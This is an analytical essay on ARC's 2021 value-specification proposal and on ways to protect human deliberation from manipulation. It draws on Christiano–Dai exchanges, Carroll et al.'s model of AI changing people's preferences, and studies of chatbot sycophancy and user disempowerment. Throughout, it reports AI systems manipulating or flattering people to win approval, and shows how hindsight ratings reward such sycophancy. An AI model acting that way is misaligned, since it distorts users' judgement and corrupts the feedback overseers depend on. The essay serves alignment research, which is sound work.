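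Christiano wasn't sure this was realistic, but he didn't think it was much harder than varying one decision, which was already difficult. He then realised that he and Dai meant different things. Dai had imagined varying the goals that AIs might have, while Christiano meant varying the advertisements that one AI considered, including those it rejected because they wouldn't have made the viewer love paperclips. Even if every AI had the same goal, most of the advertisements each considered presumably wouldn't work.

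A similar calculation exposes a weakness in the assumption that harmful influence is rare. If each advertisement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of converting a person, someone who watches 700 of them, chosen at random, has about an even chance of seeing at least one that works. Everything a person goes through over many years could affect what they conclude, so the chance per event would have to be very small. The rule fails when accidental influences all push people the same way, but it can tolerate many that push in different directions, because no single odd conclusion would then win much support.

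### Good arguments are rare too

Dai also asked why averaging wouldn't filter out good arguments along with bad ones. Suppose a man who has never thought about farming might have any of 1,000 conversations this evening. In one, a friend describes how pigs live on an intensive farm, and the man stops eating pork. Everything the friend says is true, and the man is grateful to have heard it. Averaging would filter out his new view just as it filters out the love of paperclips, because the other 999 versions of him never acquired it.

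Christiano accepted this. If all went well, he wrote, the method would filter out anything in the environment that significantly changed a person's values and that the person didn't specifically want. The man could therefore say beforehand that he wants to hear well-informed friends talk about food. The conversations would then no longer look equally good to him, and he would give the friend's more weight. But if he can't tell whether a friend is being helpful or manipulative, or even define the difference, Christiano didn't expect the method to give the AI any incentive to clarify it, so people would have to work it out themselves.

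He suggested that people could cope by separating and reflecting alone until they were wise enough to judge whom it was safe to talk to, or by talking only to people they already trusted. They could also commit early to doing without powerful AI advisers, though he warned that the time for such commitments was passing quickly. Dai said he had thought the proposal was more ambitious, and suggested ARC make clear that letting helpful arguments through would need further ideas.

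This is a serious limitation, because most people think moral progress comes from hearing good arguments. A rule that cancelled the effect of those arguments would protect people from manipulation partly by preventing them from learning. The rule might still be useful as a temporary measure, because people can usually come back to a good argument that the AI ignores today, but they may never undo a successful manipulation.

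People need to specify which arguments they want because explanation and manipulation use much the same techniques. Anyone explaining a difficult subject simplifies it, leaves things out and emphasises what will help the listener. *How much can value learning be disentangled* concludes that the difference lies in whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better, which is hard to measure without using some of our values. The post accepts that people can still rule out extreme manipulation, and its author agrees in the comments that concepts like manipulation depend on some human values but not all of them.

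### When most conditions are harmful

ARC's example of a slight change to the air that gradually drives people mad is a worse problem for the averaging rule.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 mixtures of air seem equally good to people beforehand. Ten of them, including ordinary air, leave people sane. The other 990 slowly drive people insane, until they all want a future in which everybody lives alone in the dark. If the insane people score that future 100 and the sane people score it 0, its average score is 99, so an AI following the rule would try to bring it about.

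The unusual verdict came from the manipulated woman in the paperclip example, but here it comes from the people who can still think. The averaging rule uses only the fact that a small minority reached a different conclusion under special conditions. It can't distinguish conditions an enemy chose from conditions that human reasoning needs.

The rule doesn't do much better if the deranged disagree with one another. Suppose there are 99 kinds of madness, each produced by ten of the mixtures and each with its own favourite future. Each of those futures then has as many supporters as the one sane people prefer. All 100 futures get an average score of 1, so the AI has no reason to choose the sane one.

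The problem disappears where people know what they depend on. Christiano used food as an example in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post. Hardly any of the configurations of atoms that a person could put in their mouth are nourishing, but averaging doesn't lead the AI to serve gravel, because people specifically want food and so don't regard the alternatives as equally good. If they knew that ordinary air kept them sane, they could ask for that too. The problem remains for needs they haven't discovered. For decades, for example, people added lead to petrol, and the exhaust harmed children's developing brains.

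To repair this, Christiano and colleagues propose that the AI start with a presumption in favour of the average conclusion. It could override that presumption on the grounds that conclusions deserve more trust when people reach them under the conditions most similar to those in which humans have historically lived. The AI could therefore keep the air as it is. If some change were unavoidable, it would look for the new conditions most similar to the old ones.

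ARC rejects the simpler repair of trusting whatever would have happened if nobody had asked the AI, because that default may already include an adversary. If the marketer has already paid for the advertisement to run tonight, the woman will become a paperclip enthusiast unless somebody intervenes.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on attempts to define manipulation, discusses a 2024 proposal by the alignment researcher Max Harms that uses a baseline of that kind. Harms would compare a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalise the AI for the difference. He offered this as a stopgap, because it would discourage the AI from harmless activities such as talking about the history of philosophy. The essay adds that even plain facts can change what someone wants. In the marketer's case, the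 baseline would also penalise an AI for protecting the woman, since without its help she would have come to love paperclips.

### Which resemblance matters

Whether air resembles what people have breathed before looks like a factual question. Chemists can measure the mix of gases people have breathed for thousands of years, and an AI can keep the air within that range without any knowledge of ethics.

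Other conditions are less straightforward, because humans have lived in many different ways. For most of their history, they had no writing, lived in small groups and lost a large share of their children. If an AI favoured conditions close to those, it would trust the conclusions of people who can't read over those of people who can. Nearly everyone would say literacy has improved human reasoning, but it has also changed what people conclude, and someone in a preliterate society might find it hard to tell that change from a slow derangement.

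The designers could choose a more recent reference period, such as life in 2021. That avoids the problem of literacy, but it treats changes up to 2021 as part of normal human reasoning and any later ones as suspect.

Even with the period fixed, the AI has to decide which similarities matter. Suppose some people must leave Earth for one of two settlements, one with normal gravity but only six inhabitants, and the other with 10,000 inhabitants but a third of Earth's gravity. To decide which is closer to the conditions humans are adapted to, the AI needs to know which differences affect how people think. Much of this is a factual question. Researchers could study isolated crews and people living in low gravity, and an AI might predict the effects quite accurately.

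Facts alone don't settle what to do with the prediction, though. Suppose the AI finds that life in the small settlement makes people more contemplative and less interested in company, while life in the town makes them more sociable and less patient. Both groups think clearly but gradually come to want different things. Calling one change a derangement and the other a harmless adjustment is at least partly a value judgement.

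The repair therefore brings value judgements back, but it's less clear how many. Someone could write a fairly short instruction to keep air, diet, sleep, company and the pace of change within the range that people experienced in 2021, which would take far less information than a complete ranking of outcomes. The instruction would be crude, but that may be good enough for conditions that nobody particularly wants to change. Each change that people do want, such as much longer lives, new kinds of schooling or drugs that improve memory, adds another judgement, because somebody has to decide whether the ways it differs from the past matter.

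### A danger without an enemy

ARC expects crude rules to be enough for the atmosphere because nobody is trying to get round them. A manipulator who learns that an AI checks for unusual advertisements will design one that passes the check, but the atmosphere doesn't respond to precautions. Christiano and colleagues therefore think people can do well enough by changing things slowly and conservatively, with fairly unsophisticated reasoning at first. An AI that isn't sure about a change could shield people from it or agree with other AIs to introduce it gradually.

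This seems right for accidental harm. If 990 mixtures of air are dangerous and the AI keeps the existing one, it doesn't matter how the others would cause harm. Changing things slowly also gives people time to notice problems. People did eventually notice the harm from lead in petrol, although many children had already suffered.

But an intelligent adversary can also cause harm through the environment. Suppose a company searches through thousands of food additives for one that makes people more compliant. It might choose a substance that already occurs in traditional diets, so that the change looks like a return to historical conditions. The presumption in favour of familiar conditions would then support using the additive. Averaging might catch this plan, since most additives wouldn't make people compliant, but only if the AI doesn't let the resemblance to historical conditions override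 the average. ARC's two safeguards can therefore conflict, and the AI needs a way to decide which one to trust.

The AI's own search could cause similar trouble, because an AI meant to gather resources for people might find it easier to make them pleased with poor results. ARC's answer is decoupled evaluation, in which people outside an outcome judge it, so changing the people inside can't raise its score.

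People also may not have time for slow change. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, suggests that defending against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how it can succeed. He lists such persuasion with other risks that don't involve an AI taking over, such as the mistreatment of AI systems and the concentration of power. He thinks at least one of these risks probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps lasting decades. If he is right, a society can take a slow and conservative path only if it can hold back its fastest competitors.

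### Asking what could have happened

The averaging rule relies on predictions about possible worlds, most of which never come about. This isn't much of a problem when the AI chooses what a person will see, because it has to predict the effect of each option anyway. It is harder with the marketer, because the AI doesn't control which advertisement the marketer shows. To protect people from outsiders, Christiano and colleagues have to add possible worlds for the actions that adversaries could have taken, and the AI has to predict what people would have concluded in each world.

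Such questions, called counterfactuals, can be ambiguous even when all the facts are known. Suppose the marketer shows advertisement number 412 after working out that it will convert the woman. We ask the AI what she would have concluded if the marketer had shown number 87. The AI could treat the showing of number 87 as evidence that it works, since the marketer only shows advertisements that work, and answer that she would have been converted. If it reasons like this about every advertisement, it will predict that all 1,000 would convert her, and averaging her predicted conclusions will produce an endorsement of the paperclips.

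Another way is to imagine swapping the advertisements while keeping everything else fixed, including each one's effect on her. She then stays unconverted in 999 cases out of 1,000. ARC's plan needs this second kind of answer. Statisticians similarly distinguish between observing that something has happened and intervening to make it happen.

The swap is easy to picture when the manipulator chooses from a numbered list of advertisements, but a capable manipulator may not work from a list. Just as a strong chess player doesn't seriously consider most legal moves, an expert manipulator might think of only three advertisements, all of which would work. If the set of worlds includes only the options the manipulator considered, every version of the woman becomes a convert. To get a useful average, somebody has to include advertisements that the manipulator could have shown but never thought of,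 and decide what counts as "could have".

The AI also has to be capable enough to answer. An attacker needs to predict the long-term effects of many possible actions to pick one that works. Christiano and colleagues hope that an equally sophisticated AI could make the same predictions and find that most of those actions wouldn't have led people to value paperclips. An AI that had no idea an attacker existed couldn't protect anyone. They think the most likely case is in between, where the AI knows in general terms that an attacker is at work but can't identify any of the actions the attacker considered. They hope that the AI can use the same abstract reasoning to predict roughly what the attacker will achieve and roughly what would have happened otherwise. They call this plausible but far from certain.

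Dai had a related doubt about the delegation chain, which was that an AI that is good at gaining power has to predict likely futures but may be much worse at predicting what people would say in unlikely ones. Christiano answered that he had in mind people very similar to those who would actually exist, partly because an AI would struggle to reason about very different ones. That helps with the advertisements, since a woman who saw number 87 is almost the same person as one who saw number 412. It helps less if the adversary is a powerful AI whose decisions affect the whole economy, because changing one decision could produce a very different world.

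Christiano and colleagues said counterfactuals might well remain an unsolved problem for this part of the plan even if someone solved narrow elicitation. The difficulty also arises when an AI reasons about future copies of itself, which will be weighing their own options. They knew of no other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, so they couldn't tell whether existing work on counterfactuals would help. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Christiano said there were "lots of reasonable objections" to this part of the report and to its case for narrow elicitation.

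Little of this difficulty comes from human values. What the woman would have thought after seeing number 87 is a question about cause and effect, and an AI could struggle with it while knowing exactly what she cares about. But to protect people's deliberation, the AI has to give both honest answers about what will happen and usable answers about what would have happened if its adversaries had acted differently. ARC had no method for getting the second kind.

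## From 2022: whether people can judge in advance what should influence them

Asking people about an influence before it reaches them is a simpler protection than averaging over possible worlds. The woman who comes to love paperclips after watching an advertisement would have refused to watch it if someone had told her what it would do. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher whom Christiano and colleagues thank in ARC's report, argued that much of the safety in ARC's plan comes from judging influences in advance, and that honest answers alone would not provide that safety.

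### Judging before, after and from outside

In a foresight evaluation, people judge a predicted outcome before anyone acts to bring it about, whereas in a hindsight evaluation they judge it afterwards, while living in it. ARC's plan uses decoupled evaluation, which requires only that the judges be outside the outcome.

Write *v*(*a*, *b*) for the score that people in world *b* would give to world *a*. If an AI is considering an action that leads to world *a*, then:

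foresight score = *v*(*a*, today)

hindsight score = *v*(*a*, *a*)

decoupled score = *v*(*a*, *b*), where *b* is any world other than *a*

An AI that maximizes the hindsight score can do so by making the world better or by making the people in it easier to please. With the invented figures used earlier for the woman and the advertisement, an ordinary good future gets a foresight score of 90 and the paperclips get 0. For the hindsight score, the woman in each future scores that future, and the paperclips get 100 to the ordinary future's 90.

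Foresight evaluations are automatically decoupled, since an action can't change a judgement that people made before it. But an evaluation can be decoupled without being made before the action. In ARC's delegation chain, for example, a person in one possible tomorrow judges many possible futures, most of which they would never live in.

In ARC's simplest training method, as in the SmartVault, a predictor learns from what has already happened, and people judge its predictions before the AI acts. If people instead scored each action by how they felt after living through its results, the AI would learn to produce futures that their inhabitants praise. Narrow elicitation would not prevent this, because an honest reporter would correctly answer that these people were alive, uninjured and delighted.

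### How foresight turns into hindsight

Uesato worried that people might set out to judge in advance and still end up deferring to people whom something had manipulated.

This is unlikely in the paperclip case, since anyone can see that something has gone wrong with a woman who devotes her life to paperclips. But a realistic future might contain unfamiliar technologies, ideologies and social norms, and people today might be unable to tell whether its inhabitants were happy because life had gone well or because something had changed what they wanted. Christiano agreed that the paperclip example was unrealistic in this respect. Inside ARC, researchers called such outcomes "flourishing-prime" because they would be hard to distinguish from flourishing.

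Someone who finds a possible future bewildering might judge it by how satisfied its inhabitants seem. That is in effect a hindsight evaluation, even if made years in advance, and an AI could manipulate the inhabitants to make them seem more satisfied.

Hindsight can also enter through the evidence people are given. Suppose an AI predicts what the residents of a town will write in a yearly report on their lives, and people today use these reports to rank possible futures. If something has manipulated the residents into describing their lives too favourably, that future will rank highly. In the extreme case, the AI predicts only a mark out of ten from the residents, and today's judge can only repeat it. Predicting video instead would not help if the video showed the residents writing down their mark.

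People therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the opinions of those they are checking on. In Uesato's account, narrow elicitation protects this evidence, while decoupling protects the judges. The evidence also has to be basic enough that nobody could corrupt it subtly. For example, faking footage of a town requires tampering with the cameras or replacing the town, and narrow questions should expose either. Christiano mostly agreed, but he added that basic evidence includes people living as usual, eating normal food and breathing normal air. That is much more than raw camera data, and a judge needs some idea of normal life to use it.

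Another option is to ask people in the future to judge futures other than their own. Uesato doubted that this would help much, since they too might have to judge worlds very unlike theirs. The one advantage Christiano saw was that later judges would have learned a lot in the meantime, including, he hoped, everything an AI of 2022 knew.

Uesato also considered using the AI to predict only a few well-defined observations. People would decide which action was best with help from other AI systems, for instance by listening to two of them debate. Uesato didn't expect this to work for arbitrarily capable AI, but thought it had a good chance of staying competitive until after AI transforms society. This approach would depend even more on foresight, because people would have to understand the options well enough to choose between them.

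### Choosing next year's influences this year

Christiano accepted that ELK would not directly stop an AI from manipulating people, and that ARC basically proposed to solve that problem with decoupling. He mainly disagreed with Uesato about how hard the judgements would be. He expected them to resemble the decisions people already make about what to do tomorrow, when they trust their future selves to choose sensibly about the day after. Human reasoning would not have to improve as fast as AI, because an AI would defend people while they took their time.

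Christiano didn't expect anyone in 2022 to look at a person in 2030 and know whether things were going well. Somebody in 2029 would judge whether 2030 looked good. Somebody in 2028 would already have checked that 2029 was going well, and so on back to the present. He found this a bit scary, but on reflection he thought it was no worse than the present situation, where people use their own faculties to plan the next year.

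Small steps deal well with unfamiliar futures, because a person in 2029 probably understands most of what 2030 contains, but they don't guard against manipulation that leaves no visible sign. If something quietly changes a woman's values during 2029, the forecast she checked beforehand may have looked fine, and she will judge 2031 by her changed values.

Christiano imagined catching such changes by having people decide in advance what they wanted to influence them, rather than by asking whether each influence was manipulative. An email account can work in a similar way, accepting messages only from approved senders. This approach fits the averaging rule, which already filters out changes in people's values that they didn't specifically want.

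Listing approved influences takes far less information about human values than building a theory of manipulation. A woman can approve of her sister, the public library and her choir without saying what makes an influence fair. If she forgets a good influence, she can usually add it later. By the working test for hidden difficulty, this is a promising way to protect deliberation without first defining "uncorrupted".

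But she approves a source without knowing everything that will come from it. Her sister may write letters with the help of an AI adviser whose owner wants to change both sisters' politics. The library may contain the novel Carlsmith imagined, which turns altruists into egoists. She could approve only letters that her sister wrote unaided, and narrow elicitation could reveal whether her sister had help. But if her sister has spent the year talking to friends who rely on AI advisers, even an honest, unaided letter could pass on somebody else's manipulation.

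Christiano conceded much of this and credited the point to Wei Dai. People's views develop largely through contact with other people, and that contact involves competition for status, money and support. This may make it hard to separate the social influences people want from manipulation that AI advisers make possible. The list works best for someone who reflects alone, but few people would trust the conclusions of a person who had not talked to anyone for thirty years.

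Christiano also admitted that, even without worries about alignment, people would not find it easy to become the kind of people they would want to defer to, and he didn't have much confidence that humanity would do it well. He thought it might be important to use AI to make people wiser faster than it increased their other abilities, but he regarded this as a somewhat different problem from alignment. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it is less comforting for value specification, because if these people choose badly, the AI will carry out their choice without misbehaving.

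### Human values under strain

In 2018, Dai had set out reasons for doubting people's judgement, as two neglected problems about how humans and AI interact. He started from machine learning, where trained systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make them fail. Changing a few pixels may make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. They may lead to sensible judgements only in a small range of situations and to more or less random ones elsewhere.

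One of his problems is that a well-intentioned AI might corrupt people's values by accident. It could give them power so quickly that their moral development didn't keep up, or offer them pleasures much harder to resist than today's games and social media. While trying to find out what somebody most wants, it would in effect search for whatever gets the strongest reaction from them, which might be an adversarial example. It might even answer a sincere request for moral guidance with an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

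The other problem is deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve somebody else. Dai thought attackers had an advantage because they can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the desired view. Defenders have no such measure, since nobody knows a general way to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. People could cut off all outside contact, including with other humans, but that would badly damage their moral development.

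Dai expected people with simple, settled values to do better in this contest than people who are unsure. Someone who thinks they have nothing left to learn can tell an AI to block every message that might change their mind. Christiano's list of approved influences doesn't remove this advantage. A thoughtful person's list would have to include critics, strangers and books they expect to disagree with, which would make it harder to guard than the short list a fanatic could use.

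A commenter asked Dai how people's values could be wrong about a situation when those values are the standard for judging it. Dai answered that people apply their values to a mental model of a situation, and that the model breaks down if the situation is alien enough. He considered a verdict reached this way arbitrary, like a preference caused by a cosmic ray striking someone's brain, and didn't think an AI should treat it as what the person really values. This is plausible for extreme cases, but in milder ones somebody has to decide which verdicts are arbitrary and which are discoveries, which is the old problem of choosing an idealization.

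Another commenter argued that the problem is either hopeless, because people can never identify the cases in which their values misfire, or unreal, because people who can identify them are already protected. But someone who identifies such a case in advance may not be protected when it arrives. A gambler may know at breakfast that he will regret going to the casino tonight, and not care once he is at the table. Foresight evaluation is useful for failures of this kind, which people can recognise from outside the situation but not from within it.

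Dai accepted that intuition and explicit reasoning also give some protection, because they can check each other and people tend to feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He thought these checks might stop most attempts by other humans to exploit the weakness, though he mentioned Nazism and cults as possible exceptions. He doubted that the checks would withstand a much more powerful search.

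### Whose preferences count when an AI can change them

When people judge in advance what should influence them, they rely on their present preferences, which may not deserve that authority. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of AI decision-making scores everything that happens with a single fixed function. In their model, the scores depend on the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state.

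One of their examples is an AI that can show a man conspiracy theories. In his natural state he hates this and scores the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure +100. If the AI adds up his scores as he gives them, the first three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so the AI does better by converting him. He would never have wanted any of this before he was converted, but afterwards he would want the AI to continue even if he recovered.

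Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a simple class of cases with two states of mind and a one-way change between them. If the person would give higher scores on average after the change than the AI could ever earn without it, an AI that maximizes the scores as they come in will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because a system that ignores the future has the strongest incentive to use clickbait, which attracts attention at first but erodes trust later.

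They then compared eight ways of deciding whose scores should count.

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
| Preferences at the end | It can ignore every earlier objection |
| Preferences at the start | It may stop people from changing their minds |
| Preferences people would have developed without the AI | It can't help them improve on that path |
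| Preferences at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Preferences now, with no regard to later ones | It can still influence people, and it is less capable |
| One privileged set, such as idealized preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set the person could come to have, each doing at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

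Judging by the preferences people have at the end is roughly judging in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this choice, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn a good rating by flattering them or leaving out something unwelcome.

Initial preferences correspond roughly to foresight, and they have problems too. A therapy chatbot that served a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have questioned. An AI could also lead someone away from their initial preferences while satisfying them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition motivates him to become one, but he then hates the life and rates every further step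 −10.

Christiano's year-by-year judgements avoid the worst of this, because each new judge can revise what the last one wanted. None of the eight options quite matches his proposal. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the model can't directly express preferences about how one's preferences should change, and a list of approved influences consists of such preferences. Their results therefore don't show that the list would fail.

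They do show that somebody has to supply information beyond a table of scores. Suppose the AI offers piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. The man hates the first lesson, then comes to love playing and is glad the AI persisted. Every score could be the same as before, yet many people would approve of the lessons and hardly anyone would approve of the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even someone who knows exactly what the person would prefer in each state may not be able to tell from the structure of such a case which influence is acceptable. This supports the weak claim that protecting deliberation requires value judgements, but leaves open whether a few would be enough.

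### Whether people notice

The examples in Carroll and colleagues' paper are tiny models with no human participants. Two research groups have since studied how chatbots affect real people's judgement. They looked at short conversations with 2025 chatbots, in which users had not chosen their influences beforehand and had no AI protecting them. Such studies can't show whether people could reason well over decades of protected deliberation, but they can test whether people recognise a bad influence once it has affected them. This matters for any plan that relies on hindsight.

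In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. They first gave 11 language models several thousand requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

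Experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effects. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 1,604 of the 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The approving version endorsed people's actions about as often as ordinary commercial models did.

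After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, a difference of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

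The participants showed little sign of noticing. They often described the approving chatbot as fair, honest or objective, and in the earlier version Cheng and colleagues report that they said this about as often of the other chatbot. Telling people that advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not significantly reduce its effect on them, so a warning label is unlikely to be enough. Narrow elicitation would let people know where an influence came from, but they could still be unable to discount it.

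Participants also preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the live study, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. These are hindsight evaluations, and an AI trained to maximize them would become more sycophantic. Nobody asked the participants beforehand whether they wanted an adviser that would take their side whatever they had done, and many might have said no. An experiment that let people choose an adviser in advance would test Christiano's proposal more directly.

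Cheng and colleagues write that the approving chatbot distorted people's judgement. For the imagined disputes, they could compare judgements with the forum's verdict. That verdict reflects one community's norms, although the finding about the models held up when the researchers used judgements from other online workers. The live study had no such verdict because it deliberately concerned ambiguous conflicts. It also had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The difference between the two groups shows that the advice influenced people, but not how much the approving chatbot made them self-righteous or how much the other made them feel guilty. We can't say which group ended up with worse judgement without a view about when people should apologise. Most people would share the researchers' view that more willingness to repair relationships is good,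 but it is still a value judgement.

In Stanford's account of the study (2026), the lead author, Myra Cheng, worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. If that happened, they could also become worse at judging in advance what should influence them. The experiments measured reactions to a single reply or conversation, so they don't test whether this happens.

### Distortion by a person's own standards

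Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to define distortion without relying on a community's verdict. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead this person about which species live there, pressure them into putting jobs above wildlife, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. The definition covers all three cases without specifying whether the forest ought to survive.

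The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, applied this to 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, over eight days in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so the ratings mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, such as a user handing over moral decisions to the chatbot.

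Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe type, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such conversations a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's description of AI's influence on people's personal lives as helpful in the vast majority of cases.

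The users usually took an active part. Many kept asking whether they were right or what they should say, and accepted the answer. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution, and the user then told a bigger one. The chatbot agreed with what the user already believed much more often than it invented something outright. Someone who wants this kind of reassurance might also put a reassuring adviser on their list of approved influences.

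Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

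The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements. They warn that this is not very reassuring, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Subtle manipulation, as ARC describes it, would never meet that condition.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received approving ratings more often than average. A model trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, also sometimes chose the more disempowering answer. Cheng and colleagues found similar results, and together the two studies are good evidence that people's approval after a conversation is a poor guide to whether it served them well. Sharma and colleagues add that this approval may also reflect a lasting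 human wish to defer to others.

Judging people by their own values avoids many disputes, but not all. The definition treats values as deep principles that each person has to discover for themselves. Someone who believes that moral truth comes from scripture or a teacher might reject this view. The researchers allow that deferring to others can be healthy, so such a person would not automatically count as disempowered. They also left out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, on the grounds that an AI should not empower harmful aims. That is sensible, but it requires judging which aims are harmful, whatever the user values.

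The definition is hardest to apply when somebody is torn. Suppose a man who partly wants to forgive his brother asks Claude whether he should. Advice either way will fit some of his values and go against others. If he later regrets what he did, that is some evidence that the advice was wrong for him. But regret comes only afterwards, and the people an influence has changed most are the least likely to regret it.

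## ARC researchers' own doubts about the chain of delegation

In ARC's delegation chain, the AI predicts what later delegates would want before it acts, so today's action can benefit from lessons nobody has learned yet, such as which influences people will come to regret. ARC's researchers were not sure this would work. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their definition was "not intended to be fully precise or to necessarily be desirable". They offered it to illustrate why honest answers to narrow questions may be enough, and hoped to return to the subject in later articles.

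ARC's researchers had doubts about the details of their own version, and also about any plan that relies on the judgement of later people. An illustration can survive a faulty detail if someone could fix it without learning much more about human values, but the second doubt is more serious because it would apply to every version.

In the comments on the report's announcement, Christiano said the exercise was mostly a way to find out what kinds of answers people would need from ELK and whether narrow approaches were worth exploring. ARC had looked into it far enough to feel more confident about exploring them. A research group can choose its next project based on an argument with known holes, but anyone should apply a much higher standard before giving a powerful AI this goal.

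### Why Christiano changed the definition

Wei Dai asked Christiano what was wrong with his 2012 definition, in which a simulated person with unlimited computing power eventually outputs a number for how good the world is. Christiano's main worry, which Dai had raised at the time, was that an AI might be very good at gaining power and still be unable to work out anything about such an abstract calculation. For example, an AI could run a shipping company by predicting strikes and fuel prices without ever having to predict what somebody would conclude after thinking for a million years.

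The 2021 version uses questions that such an AI should find easier. Some are simple predictions about people, such as whether a woman will be upset if she has no dinner. Others are predictions that any AI seeking power has to make anyway, such as who will control the ports next year.

Christiano had a smaller worry that the simulated people would live in circumstances so unlike ours that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. In the new version, the delegates live in the real world and an AI defends them. They can still hand a question to a simulation. Ideally, everyone in the chain would be indistinguishable from the people who will actually exist, so no delegate could infer from their surroundings that they were one of the people deciding the AI's goal.

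Christiano also wanted a definition that fits what ELK could realistically deliver. The output of the 2012 program is a mathematical fact that nobody could derive directly. An AI could reason about it only by treating the behaviour of real people as evidence about what the simulated ones would do. He didn't expect realistic forms of ELK to elicit such facts. People, with AI help, would have to decide how closely the simulated humans resemble real ones, so he thought the definition might as well refer directly to how those people reason.

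These are good reasons, but the change had a drawback. The person in the 2012 definition has nothing to do except answer the question, while a delegate in the 2021 version has a job and a family, and no particular interest in what an AI did long ago.

### How later wishes affect earlier choices

Dai asked how anyone would get the last delegate's opinion about today's action. The obvious method is to copy that person, put the copy in a virtual room and explain the situation. But the copy would then know that it wasn't living in the real world, which is what Christiano wanted to avoid.

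Christiano answered that people in the chain would ideally judge only their own future. They would say what they wanted to happen next, much as they would when instructing their AI. He added that this isn't quite enough, because by the time people know what they want, their AI may have failed to gather the resources to provide it.

Suppose an AI has to decide this year whether to spend its income on power stations or on parties. If it chooses parties, people live pleasantly for thirty years and notice nothing wrong. Then the sea rises and they ask their AI to move a city inland, which it can't afford to do but could have afforded if it had chosen power stations.

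The AI compares these futures before it spends anything. It predicts that people in the party future will want to move the city, sees that it could move the city only if it had bought the power stations, and buys them. Christiano calls this "backing up". The people in the party future only have to say what they want, not that the parties were a mistake.

The problem can also arise well before the end of the chain. An AI may become unable to defend people, or people may want it to act on some of their conclusions while they are still working out others. Christiano argued that people end up in such a position only because they can't tell that things are going badly, since otherwise an earlier delegate would have chosen differently. He therefore hoped that when people state their wishes, they don't know how good a position their AI has put them in.

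### People who would not want to be undone

Christiano doubted that the strong form of this idea could work. As people grow wiser, they may realise that something in their past was bad. If they say so, the AI will choose a different past and they will never exist, so people who care mainly about their own lives may keep quiet.

In the example, a woman in the party future might have a daughter with a man she met at one of the parties. If she guesses that complaints could lead the AI to buy power stations instead, she has a strong reason to say she is content with the city where it is. Christiano describes such people as too selfish to want to undo the AI's early behaviour, but this mother may be thinking only of her child.

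Suppose people in each future score both futures out of 100. Frank people judge by how well things turned out, and loyal people favour their own future. The numbers are invented.

| Who is judging | Score for power stations | Score for parties |
|---|---|---|
| Frank people in the power-station future | 90 | 40 |
| Frank people in the party future | 90 | 40 |
| Loyal people in the power-station future | 100 | 0 |
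| Loyal people in the party future | 0 | 100 |

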